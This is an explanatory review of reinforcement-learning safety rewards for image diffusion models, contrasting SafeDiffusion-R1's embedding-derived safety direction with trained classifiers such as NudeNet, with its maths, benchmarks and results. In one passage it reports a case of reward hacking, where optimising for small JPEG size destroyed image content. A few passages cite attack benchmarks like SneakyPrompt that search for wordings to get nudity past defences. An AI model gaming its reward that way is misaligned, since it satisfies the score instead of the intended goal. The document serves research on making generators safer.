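# Safety rewards for image-generating diffusion models: embedding-based signals compared with trained safety classifiers

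## How a diffusion model is trained against a safety reward

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through a series of denoising steps. Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released diffusion models that first appeared in 2022, generates images to match a user's text description (the prompt). These models will also generate nudity, gore and other harmful material. Safety post-training is further training of a finished model so that it produces less of this material.

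One way to train a diffusion model against a safety reward is reinforcement learning. The model generates images, a scoring function gives each image a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring images more likely. Some researchers compute the reward from CLIP, a general model trained on image-caption pairs to represent images and texts as embeddings, which are vectors in a shared space where similar meanings lie close together. Others use a safety classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to predict whether an image is unsafe. The training loop is much the same either way, and some of a safety reward's successes and failures come from the loop rather than the score.

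### From noise to image

Pretraining adds a little Gaussian noise to real images at each of many steps, until no picture remains. A neural network receives a partly noised image and the step number, and learns to predict the added noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network predicts, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026), the main experiment with an embedding-based safety reward, uses 50 sampling steps per image on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

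The network receives the prompt as an extra input at every denoising step. It was trained on captioned images, so it has learned to denoise differently for "a red bicycle" than for "a bowl of soup", and the same starting noise produces different images under different prompts.

A diffusion model can learn to generate harmful images without anyone intending it, because it is pretrained on enormous numbers of captioned images from the web. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites LAION-5B, a web-crawled collection in which unsafe and even illegal images survived the filtering. A model trained on such a collection learns from those images too. Developers can filter the model's prompts or outputs, but this leaves the model itself unchanged, and anyone who has the weights can turn the filter off. Cleaning the data and retraining is expensive and does little about harms that are noticed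 only later. The remaining option is to change the weights of the trained model.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

The pretraining loss compares the noise the model predicts with the noise that was added to the image, so it has no term for a judgement such as "this picture is unsafe". Reinforcement learning can use such a judgement as a reward, but its standard methods require the probability that the model would generate a given output, which is intractable for a whole diffusion image.

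Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. They named the method DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimization. The state at step t consists of the prompt c, the step number and the current noisy image xₜ. The action is the slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁. Because the sampler draws xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian bell curve with a known spread σₜ around the network's prediction μ, the probability of each action follows from a short formula:

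log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, t, c)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

At each denoising step, a random draw is more probable the closer it falls to the network's prediction. Only the finished image x₀ receives a reward, r(x₀, c). Training follows the gradient of the log-probability of the draw at every step, multiplied by that reward. When an image receives a high reward, the update therefore shifts the network's predictions towards the random draws that produced it.

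An older recipe, reward-weighted regression, treats the whole image as a single action and simply gives well-scored images more weight in the ordinary denoising loss. Black and colleagues compared the two on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three rewards, and DDPO reached higher scores on each for the same number of calls to the reward function. (Kumar and colleagues class DDPO as an "offline" method that learns from images generated in advance. That does not fit the original description, in which the model draws fresh samples with its current weights in every round.)

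DDPO needs only a number from the reward, so an embedding score can be replaced with a classifier without changing the rest of the training loop. The 2023 paper used several kinds of reward. One was the size of the image as a JPEG file. Another was the score from an aesthetics predictor, a linear model on top of CLIP embeddings, trained on 176,000 human ratings. A third used the vision-language model LLaVA to describe the generated image and measured how similar the description was to the prompt. When the reward favoured small files, training led the model to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. Black and colleagues left open what happens when training pushes a reward too far, but The Decoder's *New method improves Stable Diffusion without training data* reports that the model eventually destroyed all meaningful image content in every task. This is an early case of reward hacking,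 which means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

The reward is also a single number given after dozens of steps, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) attribute noisy updates to this in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*. They add a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the unfinished image. The update then replaces the raw reward with the advantage, which is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction and measures how much better the image turned out than expected.

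### Comparing images within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets an advantage without a critic. The method comes from language models; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper. Its use for image generation took off in mid-2025, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026). The idea is to generate several images for the same prompt and use their average as the expectation:

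A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ)

Here r is the reward of one image and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four images for one prompt receive rewards of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.036, so the advantages are roughly −1.39, −0.28, +0.28 and +1.39. Training makes the steps that produced the last two images more probable and the steps that produced the first two less probable.

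Adding half a point to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Kumar and colleagues consider this a strength for safety work because, they say, rewards on unsafe prompts are higher and vary more than rewards on harmless ones, and would have too much influence on the whole model without the normalisation. The drawback is that the advantage only compares images within a group, so it doesn't show whether any of them is safe enough. If all four images show what training is supposed to remove, the least bad one still gets an advantage of +1.39. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which could easily happen with a classifier that returns only a yes or a no.

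To improve on a prompt, the model must already produce better images for it occasionally, or training on other prompts must carry over to it. Black and colleagues give the example of "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model never depicted successfully. They judged that this prompt would hardly have improved if the model had trained on it alone, and credited its improvement to training on the other animals and activities.

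Generating images is the slow part, so the algorithm makes several updates from one batch. The weights then differ slightly from the ones that produced the images, and a ratio keeps track of the difference at each step:

ρ = p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

The quantity that training maximises, averaged over images and steps, is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. Take the image with advantage +1.39. Raising ρ increases the objective until ρ reaches 1 + ε, after which there is nothing more to gain from that step in this batch. For an image with a negative advantage the gain runs out at 1 − ε. Kumar and colleagues set ε at 0.0001, so the incentive disappears once the probability of a step has moved by a hundredth of one per cent. (Their group size is harder to pin down: the paper gives it as 4 images per prompt in one place and 16 in another.)

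Clipping limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still add up to a very different model. GRPO therefore usually includes a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and a fixed reference copy, normally the model before post-training. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here both are Gaussians with the same variance, so for each step the divergence is the squared distance between the two models' predictions, divided by twice that variance.

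The best evidence that the KL penalty matters comes from outside safety. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a human-preference reward with and without the penalty. Without it, image quality held up but the images lost their variety. With a well-chosen β, the model reached the same high reward and the images stayed varied, though training took longer. Stopping training early did not have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues also use a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.5, but they describe it as keeping the model close to its previous iteration. If that wording is exact, their penalty constrains the model less than one tied to the original model would, because the reference point changes during training.

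*Flow-GRPO* applies GRPO to newer image generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, that use flow matching. In its usual form, flow matching follows a deterministic path from noise to image. Each starting noise therefore gives only one image, which leaves little to explore, and the step probabilities that GRPO needs take a lot of computation. *Flow-GRPO* replaces the deterministic path with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every noise level. It also uses only 10 steps per image during training, but keeps the usual 40 for generating images afterwards. This training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark of whether images show the objects, counts, colours and positions that the prompt asks for. The reward was for correct composition, so the result is little evidence about safety, but it does show that the optimiser can raise a score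 substantially.

### When the prompt is unsafe

Most rewards for image generators measure some mixture of beauty and faithfulness to the prompt. The simplest CLIP reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the prompt. HPSv2, a CLIP model fine-tuned on human choices between images, gives a score of the same form that also reflects which images people like. Training maximises the average score over all prompts and all images the model generates for them.

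When a prompt asks for a naked person, the best match is an image of a naked person. In a GRPO group, the most explicit of the four images would therefore tend to earn the positive advantage, and training would make the model better at producing what its developers want it to stop producing. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a conflict between fidelity to the prompt and safety of the content, which every safety reward has to resolve.

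Kumar and colleagues reasonably object that if developers leave unsafe prompts out of training, the model is never trained on the inputs that cause the trouble. Another option is a reward that ignores the prompt, which Vysotskyi and colleagues use in their experiment on nudity. A public detector, a vision transformer fine-tuned to recognise "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, outputs a probability p, and the reward is r = 1 − p. This reward doesn't measure whether the image matches the prompt, and a picture of a blank wall should score very well, so any faithfulness to the prompt has to come from elsewhere in the training. Kumar and colleagues do use the prompt in their reward. When a prompt looks unsafe, they shift its embedding along a "safety direction", which they compute from short descriptions of safe and unsafe things, and reward similarity to the shifted embedding.

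Whether a picture is acceptable is a judgement, so an automated safety score reflects the definition of "unsafe" chosen by its makers or implicit in its training data. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes rewards from rule-based checks or automated evaluators as objective, stable training signals. That description is fair for tasks such as counting the apples in a picture, but less so for safety.

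### What "reward-model-free" can mean

Papers in this field like to advertise that they do without a reward model, and they mean different things by it.

Some methods compute no reward and learn instead from pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred image relative to a frozen reference model and lowers that of the rejected one. Its loss is −log S(β log(p/p_ref) for the preferred image − β log(p/p_ref) for the rejected one), where S is the logistic function. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, had people choose between two images and applied the loss one denoising step at a time, because handling the whole chain at once would have taken more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory. They argue that their method, D3PO, gives the same result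 as training against an ideal reward model, given some assumptions about how rewards are distributed. AlignGuard (Liu and colleagues), also called SafetyDPO, uses no human judges. A language model writes an unsafe prompt around one of 723 harmful concepts and then rewrites it without the harmful part, and the image generator draws both. One loss term trains the generator to prefer the safe picture even when the prompt is unsafe. A second does the same for the safe prompt, so that the generator does not learn to disregard prompts in general. Liu and colleagues train a separate small add-on for each category of harm, such as hate or violence, and merge the add-ons at the end. The method assumes that the rewritten prompt yields the better picture, so its judgement about safety depends entirely on the rewriting. Kumar and colleagues object that such a dataset stays fixed while the model changes,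 so it cannot account for unsafe images that appear only during training.

The reward in *SafeDiffusion-R1* comes from HPSv2, a learned model of human preferences that Kumar and colleagues themselves call a reward model. Their claim to use no "learned reward model" can mean, more narrowly, that nobody trained a model specifically to tell safe images from unsafe ones. The safety part of the reward comes from the geometry of an existing embedding space.

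A reward can also be a hand-written formula. JPEG file size is the purest case. In *Flow-GRPO*, the reward for counting is 1 minus the relative error, so a picture with three apples earns 0.6 if the prompt asked for five. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues tried a very blunt safety reward, training only on unsafe prompts and multiplying the CLIP score by −1. Formulas like these often depend on a learned model, such as the object detector that finds the apples, so only the rule itself is hand-written. The safety direction belongs in this category as well as with the embedding methods, because people choose the phrases that define it.

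Preference pairs don't provide a score for a new image, so they aren't part of the comparison between embedding signals and safety classifiers. The alternatives to a trained safety classifier are a score from a general embedding model and a hand-written rule. In practice, the two are usually combined, with the rule built on top of the embedding model.

### How the experiments keep score

Kumar and colleagues evaluate their models with tools that were already standard in papers on safe image generation. The prompts come from I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. *AlignGuard* lists an "inappropriate probability" of 0.36 for I2P, compared with 0.06 for 3,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

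Two detectors are then run on the images. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and its results are usually reported as a total count over the benchmark. Kumar and colleagues count detections with a confidence of at least 0.6 and report 646 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. That count includes feet, bellies and armpits as well as genitals and breasts. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, labels each image appropriate or inappropriate and covers all seven categories. It flags 48.9% of the original model's images, ranging from 37.5% for harassment to 60.2% for sexual content. Both detectors are trained models that make errors, so a fall in either number may differ from the actual fall in unsafe content.

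The remaining measures check whether the model can still generate images well. GenEval has 553 prompts in six tasks, and Kumar and colleagues generate four images for each prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a low baseline, scoring 42.08% overall and 3% on placing one object correctly relative to another. FID measures the distance between a collection of generated images and a collection of real ones, so lower is better. Because it compares whole collections, it can rise when the style of the images shifts, even if each image looks fine. Kumar and colleagues interpret their own FID results this way.

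## The case for a reward built from embeddings

Before a safety classifier can help train an image generator, someone has to collect images, label them as safe or unsafe, and train the classifier on those labels. Kumar and colleagues consider this work avoidable because they assume that an image-text model such as CLIP already represents the difference between a pornographic picture and a wholesome one well enough to train the generator on. Their method, SafeDiffusion-R1, derives that difference from eight short phrases, so it needs no images labelled as safe or unsafe and no separately trained classifier.

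Some of Kumar and colleagues' arguments for an embedding-based reward apply to any reward. Their objection to fixed datasets applies to preference pairs but not to a trained classifier, which can score new images just as well. On the model card for their released weights, they add that their target stays fixed during training because the text encoder is frozen, but a frozen classifier also provides a fixed target.

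The more distinctive argument is that embeddings can guide the generator towards a safe alternative, whereas a reward that only penalises nudity doesn't indicate what to draw instead. SafeDiffusion-R1 shifts the embedding of the user's prompt towards safety while keeping much of the prompt's meaning. If the prompt asks for a naked woman on a beach, an image of a clothed woman on a beach should receive a higher reward than either a nude or a blank wall.

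The reward is also smooth, giving every image its own decimal score, so uninformative ties within a group are rare. Kumar and colleagues compare it with a variant in which the vision-language model LLaVA triggers a fixed penalty, and they attribute that variant's poorer images to its discrete, non-differentiable signal. Discreteness is a reasonable explanation, though differentiability is irrelevant because GRPO never differentiates the reward. The objection to discreteness applies to yes-or-no verdicts, but most classifiers also output a probability, which is as smooth as a similarity score.

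### From eight phrases to a reward

The method begins with two lists of anchor phrases. The three unsafe phrases are "pornographic material", "explicit sexual content and nudity", and "an image with naked people engaged in sexual acts". The five safe phrases include "appropriate image", "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons", and "a safe", which looks truncated and, as written, refers to a strongbox.

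Kumar and colleagues embed all eight phrases with the text encoder of HPSv2, average each list, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives the safety direction:

v = (z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe) / ‖z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe‖

They compute v once, before training starts. For each prompt they then take its embedding z_T, also of length 1, and calculate a text score:

s = z_T · v

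A negative score s marks the prompt as unsafe. Because v is a scaled difference of averages, s is negative exactly when the prompt is more similar, on average, to the three unsafe phrases than to the five safe ones. The sign of s therefore sorts the training prompts into safe and unsafe without anyone labelling them.

If the prompt counts as unsafe, the method replaces its embedding with a steered target:

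z_T′ = (z_T + αv) / ‖z_T + αv‖

The reward for an image with embedding z_I is then z_I · z_T′, the cosine similarity between the image and the steered target. For all other prompts, the reward is the ordinary similarity z_I · z_T.

The steering strength α is 0.5, which turns the target by at most 30 degrees from the original prompt. If a prompt's text score is below −0.5, its target would still point to the unsafe side after steering. Kumar and colleagues chose 0.5 by trying several values and comparing how often validation prompts produced nudity. They therefore used some measure of nudity in images to choose α, even though no nudity detector supplies the reward.

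The rest of training follows the GRPO loop. The images in a group start from the same noise and differ because the sampler adds fresh noise during denoising. The updates change only a small network add-on that has about 2.4 million parameters (under 0.3% of the total), and skip the first 10 of the 50 denoising steps. For the main experiments, Kumar and colleagues combined about 1,900 prompts for nudity, generated with the language model Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about counting, colours and the arrangement of objects.

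Steering affects only the reward. The generator still receives the original prompt, both in training and in use, and has to learn to produce a safe image for it. If Kumar and colleagues had given it the steered embedding instead, it would have learned to produce safe images for steered prompts, and anyone with the weights could have left out the steering. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a safety loss that retrains the text encoder to place unsafe prompts near precomputed safe vectors and the embedding of nudity near a neutral one. Someone could undo this protection by restoring the original text encoder. SafeDiffusion-R1 leaves the text encoder unchanged and retrains the network that draws the image.

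The paper is inconsistent about when steering applies. Its equation 5 includes the test for an unsafe prompt, but Algorithm 1 steers every prompt. On their project page and the model card, Kumar and colleagues describe steering for unsafe prompts only, so the equation is probably right. If the algorithm is right, a picture of a red bicycle also gets a higher reward for resembling a wholesome photo. That would do little harm to safety, but it would change the style of ordinary images. Checking the public training code could settle the question.

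### The classifier inside the reward

The formula becomes easier to interpret within a single GRPO group. All the images in a group share a prompt, so the length ‖z_T + αv‖ is the same for each of them. A factor common to all the rewards drops out when GRPO normalises them (apart from the tiny constant δ). For an unsafe prompt, the steered reward therefore ranks the images by

z_I · z_T + α (z_I · v)

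The left-hand term is the ordinary reward for matching the prompt. The right-hand term does not depend on the prompt at all. Written out, it contains

z_I · v = (average similarity to the safe phrases − average similarity to the unsafe phrases) / ‖z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe‖

SafeDiffusion-R1 scores safety with an untrained linear classifier. It multiplies each coordinate of the image's embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results, as a simple trained classifier on top of CLIP does. But its weights come from the average embeddings of two lists of phrases rather than from training on labelled images.

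A clothed woman on a beach scores higher than a blank wall because of z_I · z_T, the ordinary prompt-matching term. A developer could keep that term and replace z_I · v with a trained classifier's score, and a safe picture of the requested scene would still score higher. This weakens the most distinctive part of the argument for embeddings. It is still disputed whether eight phrases separate safe images from unsafe ones as well as a model trained for the purpose, and whether the work saved justifies any loss of accuracy.

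The untrained version depends on the assumption that a difference between texts carries over to images. A list of phrases can also mean something other than its writer intended. For instance, if the word "no" has little effect on HPSv2's text embeddings, the phrase containing "no nudity, no gore, no weapons" would lie close to the unsafe phrases and weaken the contrast.

Kumar and colleagues tested the direction by rewriting safe and unsafe prompts with synonyms, bare keywords and negations, then plotting the safety score of the steered text against α. The score rose steadily in every case. This is only weak evidence that the direction is sound, because adding more of v to a vector always turns it towards v, so the score would have risen for any direction, including a random one. A more informative test would compute z_I · v for images that people had already labelled and check how well it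 separated the safe ones from the unsafe ones. The results below are indirect evidence that it does so reasonably well for nudity.

### A small worked example

An invented two-dimensional example shows how steering affects a group. The horizontal axis is the safety direction, so v = (1, 0), and the vertical axis represents the scene that the prompt describes. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, but the other coordinates don't matter here.

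Suppose an unsafe prompt has the embedding (−0.3, 0.954). Its text score is −0.3, so the method steers it by adding 0.5 to the first coordinate, which gives (0.2, 0.954). Scaling this back to length 1 gives about (0.205, 0.979). Suppose also that the generator has produced three images: an explicit one, a safe version of the same scene, and a harmless image of something else.

| Image | Safety | Scene | Plain reward | Plain advantage | Steered reward | Steered advantage |
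|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.282 | +0.89 | 0.248 | +0.62 |
| Safe version | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.233 | +0.50 | 0.265 | +0.79 |
| Unrelated | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.005 | −1.40 | 0.036 | −1.41 |

The plain reward scores the explicit image highest. As proponents promise, steering gives the safe version of the scene the highest score and the unrelated picture a much lower one, even though the unrelated picture is the safest of the three.

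The steering strength needed depends on the images. Here, the explicit image scores about 0.049 higher on matching the prompt, and the safe version scores 0.13 higher on the safety axis. The safe version therefore ranks above the explicit one once α exceeds 0.049 / 0.13, or roughly 0.37. If the safe version had matched the prompt a little less closely, α = 0.5 might not have been enough.

In the last column, the explicit image no longer ranks first, but its advantage is still +0.62 because the unrelated picture lowers the group's average. Training on this group would therefore make the explicit image more likely, though by less than the safe version. For these three images, α would have to exceed about 1.16 to give the explicit one a negative advantage, and Kumar and colleagues already warn of some risk of over-correction between 0.8 and 1.0.

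The method can still work despite this. A generator that follows its prompts will rarely draw something unrelated, and in a group of three equally explicit images and one safe version, the explicit images would each get an advantage of −0.58 and the safe one +1.73. Real embeddings may also give explicit images lower rewards than the invented ones do. Kumar and colleagues report that explicit images receive less than 0.08 under the steered reward, compared with 0.25 to 0.30 for images on harmless prompts. Replacing 0.248 with 0.08 in the table would change the explicit image's advantage from +0.62 to about −0.47. If that figure is typical, the safety term is much stronger in practice than in this example.

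### The learned model underneath

HPSv2 supplies both encoders for this reward. To train and test it, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, collected 798,090 choices between pairs of images that had the same prompt. They employed 50 contractors to label the pairs and seven to check the labels. They then fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the training portion of these choices to give the preferred image the higher similarity to the prompt. On the test portion, HPSv2 predicted the preferred image 83.3% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the original CLIP model. Two people agreed with each other 78.1% of the time.

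SafeDiffusion-R1 therefore inherits a learned reward, but its training labels reflect how attractive an image is and how well it fits its prompt, not whether it is safe. Wu and colleagues removed prompts that an automatic filter scored as likely to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable, and passed the rest through the safety checker of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, so their annotators must have seen few explicit images. Whatever HPSv2 represents about nudity must come mostly from CLIP's original training. This supports the claim that nobody trained this reward to tell safe images from unsafe ones.

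HPSv2 was also well matched to the generator it was used to train. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that Kumar and colleagues trained, had produced 101,869 of the images in Wu and colleagues' dataset, so HPSv2 learned what people like partly from that generator's own output. A developer working with a recent model could not count on the same advantage. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a successor, reports that the HPSv2 data lacks high-quality real photographs and images from the leading generators of 2025.

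A preference model also rewards qualities that nobody asked for. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of optimising images for such rewards. It kept the weights of three fast image generators fixed and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the reward. In one test, the prompts did not mention race, but a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White after optimisation with HPS or a similar model called ImageReward. With another preference model, PickScore, the rate of "not safe for work" images rose by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. HPS did not have the worst result on that measure, but the finding shows that a reward for general appeal can work against a safety goal.

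These experiments did not use GRPO, so they don't show that SafeDiffusion-R1 has changed who appears in its images. But the bias comes from the reward, and the steered reward keeps the entire HPSv2 prompt-matching term. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* reports that CLIP-based rewards encode perceived demographics and that GRPO can amplify the resulting bias. Kumar and colleagues measured nudity, inappropriate content, composition and image quality, none of which would reveal a demographic change.

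The remedy proposed in that work resembles steering. It finds directions in the reward's feature space that correspond to demographic traits and removes them before computing the reward. This is modest support for the idea that a single direction can capture a socially meaningful concept. However, the directions come from a linear probe, which is a small trained classifier, rather than from averaged phrases.

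A developer could avoid the preference data by building the same reward on plain CLIP. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) suggests that this would remove at least one bias. The study found evidence that five human-preference models favour attractive faces, ImageReward less than the others, while CLIP behaved differently. But Abdel Magid and colleagues found that plain CLIP has a racial bias, generally ranking photos of Black people below those of other racial groups.

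### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The main variant of SafeDiffusion-R1 reduced the number of NudeNet detections on I2P from 646 to 31. This total understates the improvement because 27 of the 31 remaining detections are feet, bellies and armpits. Detections of female breasts, genitalia and buttocks fell from 258 to 3.

This puts the method among the best in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, though not at the top. UCE and RECE, which edit the generator's weights directly to erase a concept, left 182 and 66 detections. Two more recent methods, AdvUnlearn and SAeUron, left 23 and 18. The figure of 15 in the paper's abstract comes from a more aggressive variant with only unsafe anchors, which did much worse on other kinds of harm. The abstract pairs it with an inappropriate-content rate of 18.07% that only the main variant achieved. The project page lists the two variants separately.

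The effect does not seem to depend on which sampler the user chooses. Diffusion models work with many samplers, some of which add fresh noise at each step while others follow a fixed path. Kumar and colleagues trained with one sampler and tested nine, using 2,258 nudity prompts. With every sampler, the original model's average unsafe score stayed above 0.6, while the trained model's was close to zero by the end of training. This is good evidence that the change is in the weights, but weaker evidence about prompts from other sources, because the test prompts were generated in much the same way as the training prompts.

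In the model card, Kumar and colleagues report that 1,000 prompts from the MMA-Diffusion benchmark, designed to get around safety measures, succeeded 22.6% of the time against the original model and 2.6% of the time against a SafeDiffusion-R1 model trained with the eight phrases.

The card also makes it harder to tell which model produced the main results. The paper reports using the five safe and three unsafe phrases in the main experiments, but the card lists 25 safe and 20 unsafe phrases for the "main paper checkpoint". The card also reports 15 detections for this checkpoint, a result the paper reports for the variant with only unsafe anchors. The card lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model, whereas the paper lists 1.4. The paper also describes a model with an enlarged set of anchors whose GenEval score collapsed to 10.8, which is hard to reconcile with the card's 47.83% for the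 larger set. These may be clerical errors, but they matter because the choice of phrases defines the reward. As of October 2026, no known independent replication or later revision resolves them.

A nudity count also can't show whether a model still draws what people ask for. A grey square has no armpits. For this, Kumar and colleagues use GenEval, with one model trained on both sets of prompts and another on the nudity prompts alone:

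| GenEval task | Original model | Nudity and composition prompts | Nudity prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.81% | 99.06% | 96.88% |
| Two objects | 39.65% | 61.36% | 43.94% |
| Counting | 31.56% | 30.00% | 35.00% |
| Colours | 74.73% | 76.33% | 78.19% |
| Position | 3.00% | 9.75% | 4.00% |
| Colours of two objects | 5.75% | 10.50% | 6.75% |
| Overall | 42.08% | 47.83% | 44.12% |

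A rise from 42.08% to 47.83% is unusual for a safety method. RECE, for example, lowered the score to 38.36%. But most of the gain comes from the 7,100 composition prompts, which Kumar and colleagues describe as similar to GenEval. Training on them with a reward for matching the prompt would probably improve the score even without steering.

The model trained only on nudity prompts is a better test of how safety training affects composition. Its score rose by two points. If the 2,212 test images were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be about one point, so the rise could be a small improvement or chance. More importantly, the result is evidence against a serious loss, which suggests that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can be trained to produce less nudity without becoming much worse at composition.

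Kumar and colleagues also report that the average CLIP similarity between images and prompts barely changed, from 0.313 to 0.311, but CLIP similarity can miss damage that a task-based benchmark such as GenEval detects. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compares four other safety methods on the same base model. One of them, STEREO, reduced the colour score on a composition benchmark from 0.37 to 0.29 but the CLIP score only from 0.31 to 0.30.

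### The rise in FID

The least favourable result is FID, which rose from 37.35 to 52.28 on 3,000 COCO captions. ESD, another concept-erasure method, raised it only to 40.73. UCE left it almost unchanged at 37.41 but removed much less nudity.

The increase must have come from something in the reward that made the images less like ordinary photographs. Kumar and colleagues attribute it mainly to training on synthetic images, which differ from the real COCO photographs used for the comparison. This explanation is not very convincing, because the original model's images are also synthetic and score 37.35. GRPO also doesn't change a model merely by training it on its own output, since the updates depend on differences in reward.

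HPSv2's emphasis on aesthetics is a plausible cause. *Human Preference Score* (2023), which introduced the first version of the model, found that CLIP scores put more emphasis on how well an image matches its prompt, while the preference score put more on aesthetic quality. Most of the training prompts were harmless, and for those the HPSv2 score was the entire reward. A generator trained this way might well learn to make more polished images than the snapshots in COCO. If the code steers every prompt, as Algorithm 1 does, the safe phrases would also affect the images.

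Kumar and colleagues also suggest that some competing methods achieve a low FID by losing variety or smoothing out textures. But losing variety normally raises FID, because FID compares the spread of the two image collections as well as their averages. Kumar and colleagues' own model could be the one with less variety. *Flow-GRPO* observed a loss of variety when training against a preference reward without a KL penalty, and the penalty in SafeDiffusion-R1 may be weaker than usual because its reference point moves.

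FID can't distinguish a shift towards glossier pictures, which would bother few users, from a loss of variety, which would be a real drawback. Comparing several images per prompt before and after training would show whether variety has fallen, and human raters could judge whether the new style is worse.

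## The case for a trained safety classifier as the reward

Kumar and colleagues built their safety score from eight phrases, so they did not have to label images or train a classifier. Researchers who use a classifier as the reward think the labelling and training are worth doing.

They argue, roughly, that a safety reward should respond to what is in the picture, and that a classifier trained on pictures does this directly. Labelled examples can teach it distinctions that would be awkward to put into a phrase. They add that anyone with new labelled images can measure its error rate, and that when the definition of "unsafe" changes, developers can swap in another classifier and run the same training again.

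The classifier's most important advantage is that it judges the picture. SafeDiffusion-R1, at least according to its equation, steers the reward only when the prompt looks unsafe, and many prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. *ShieldDiff* (2024), an early experiment with a classifier as the reward, gives the example of a request for a celebrity's "boudoir photoshoot" for a fashion brand, which led the original Stable Diffusion to produce a nude. If the text score of such a prompt is positive, SafeDiffusion-R1 falls back on plain prompt matching, which may well favour the nude, whereas a classifier penalises it whatever the prompt was.

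### Drawing the line with labels

*ShieldDiff*, an unreviewed preprint, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO and used NudeNet for the safety part of the reward. It counts five kinds of body parts as unsafe: buttocks, anuses, female breasts, female genitalia and male genitalia. Feet, armpits, bellies and male chests don't count. The reward weights each unsafe part by how much it adds to the level of nudity.

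The list amounts to a small content policy that a developer can edit. Phrases give much coarser control. Someone using SafeDiffusion-R1 who wanted to allow bare male chests but not bare female ones would have to search for wordings that shift the safety direction by the right amount, then generate images to check the result.

Labelling body parts also has limits, because NudeNet's labels don't distinguish pornography from a classical sculpture. *ShieldDiff* presents the removal of nudity from paintings, sketches and sculptures as a success, though a museum would probably consider it a flaw.

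*ShieldDiff* also includes a small audit. It attacked its trained model with SneakyPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to search for wordings that get nudity past a defence. NudeNet flagged 3.3% of the resulting images, compared with 18.7% for SafeGen, a method that teaches the generator to blur sexual content. *ShieldDiff* shows flagged images from its own model and reports that none of them contains nudity, so the detector was too strict. Developers could audit the safety direction in the same way, but a classifier such as NudeNet names a body part with each mistake, which makes it easier to see what went wrong.

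The best evidence that developers can swap one classifier for another comes from Vysotskyi and colleagues, who used the same training method to remove twenty kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time. They first trained a CLIP-based classifier to recognise all twenty. To remove cats, they rewarded images according to the probability the classifier gave to anything other than a cat, and to remove towers they changed only the target class.

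They then prompted each model for the removed object in 51 artistic styles and ran a separate classifier, supplied with the benchmark, on the images. On average, the classifier failed to find the removed object in 95.37% of the images, the highest figure among the eleven methods compared. But other objects suffered considerably. The classifier recognised them in only 81.64% of images on average, and in 64.76% after fishes were removed. With SalUn, another unlearning method, the classifier missed the removed object less often (86.91%) but recognised other objects in 96.35% of images.

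Swapping classifiers works, but it requires a classifier for the new target, and a new kind of harm may not have one. An embedding reward needs only a new phrase. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) combines a classifier with CLIP to remove nudity, but to remove the style of particular artists, it drops the classifier and trains on the CLIP part of the reward alone.

### Keeping the image on topic

Because a safety classifier doesn't take the prompt as input, *ShieldDiff* adds the CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt to the reward. It reports that training on the nudity reward alone somewhat reduced the model's image quality and its ability to follow prompts.

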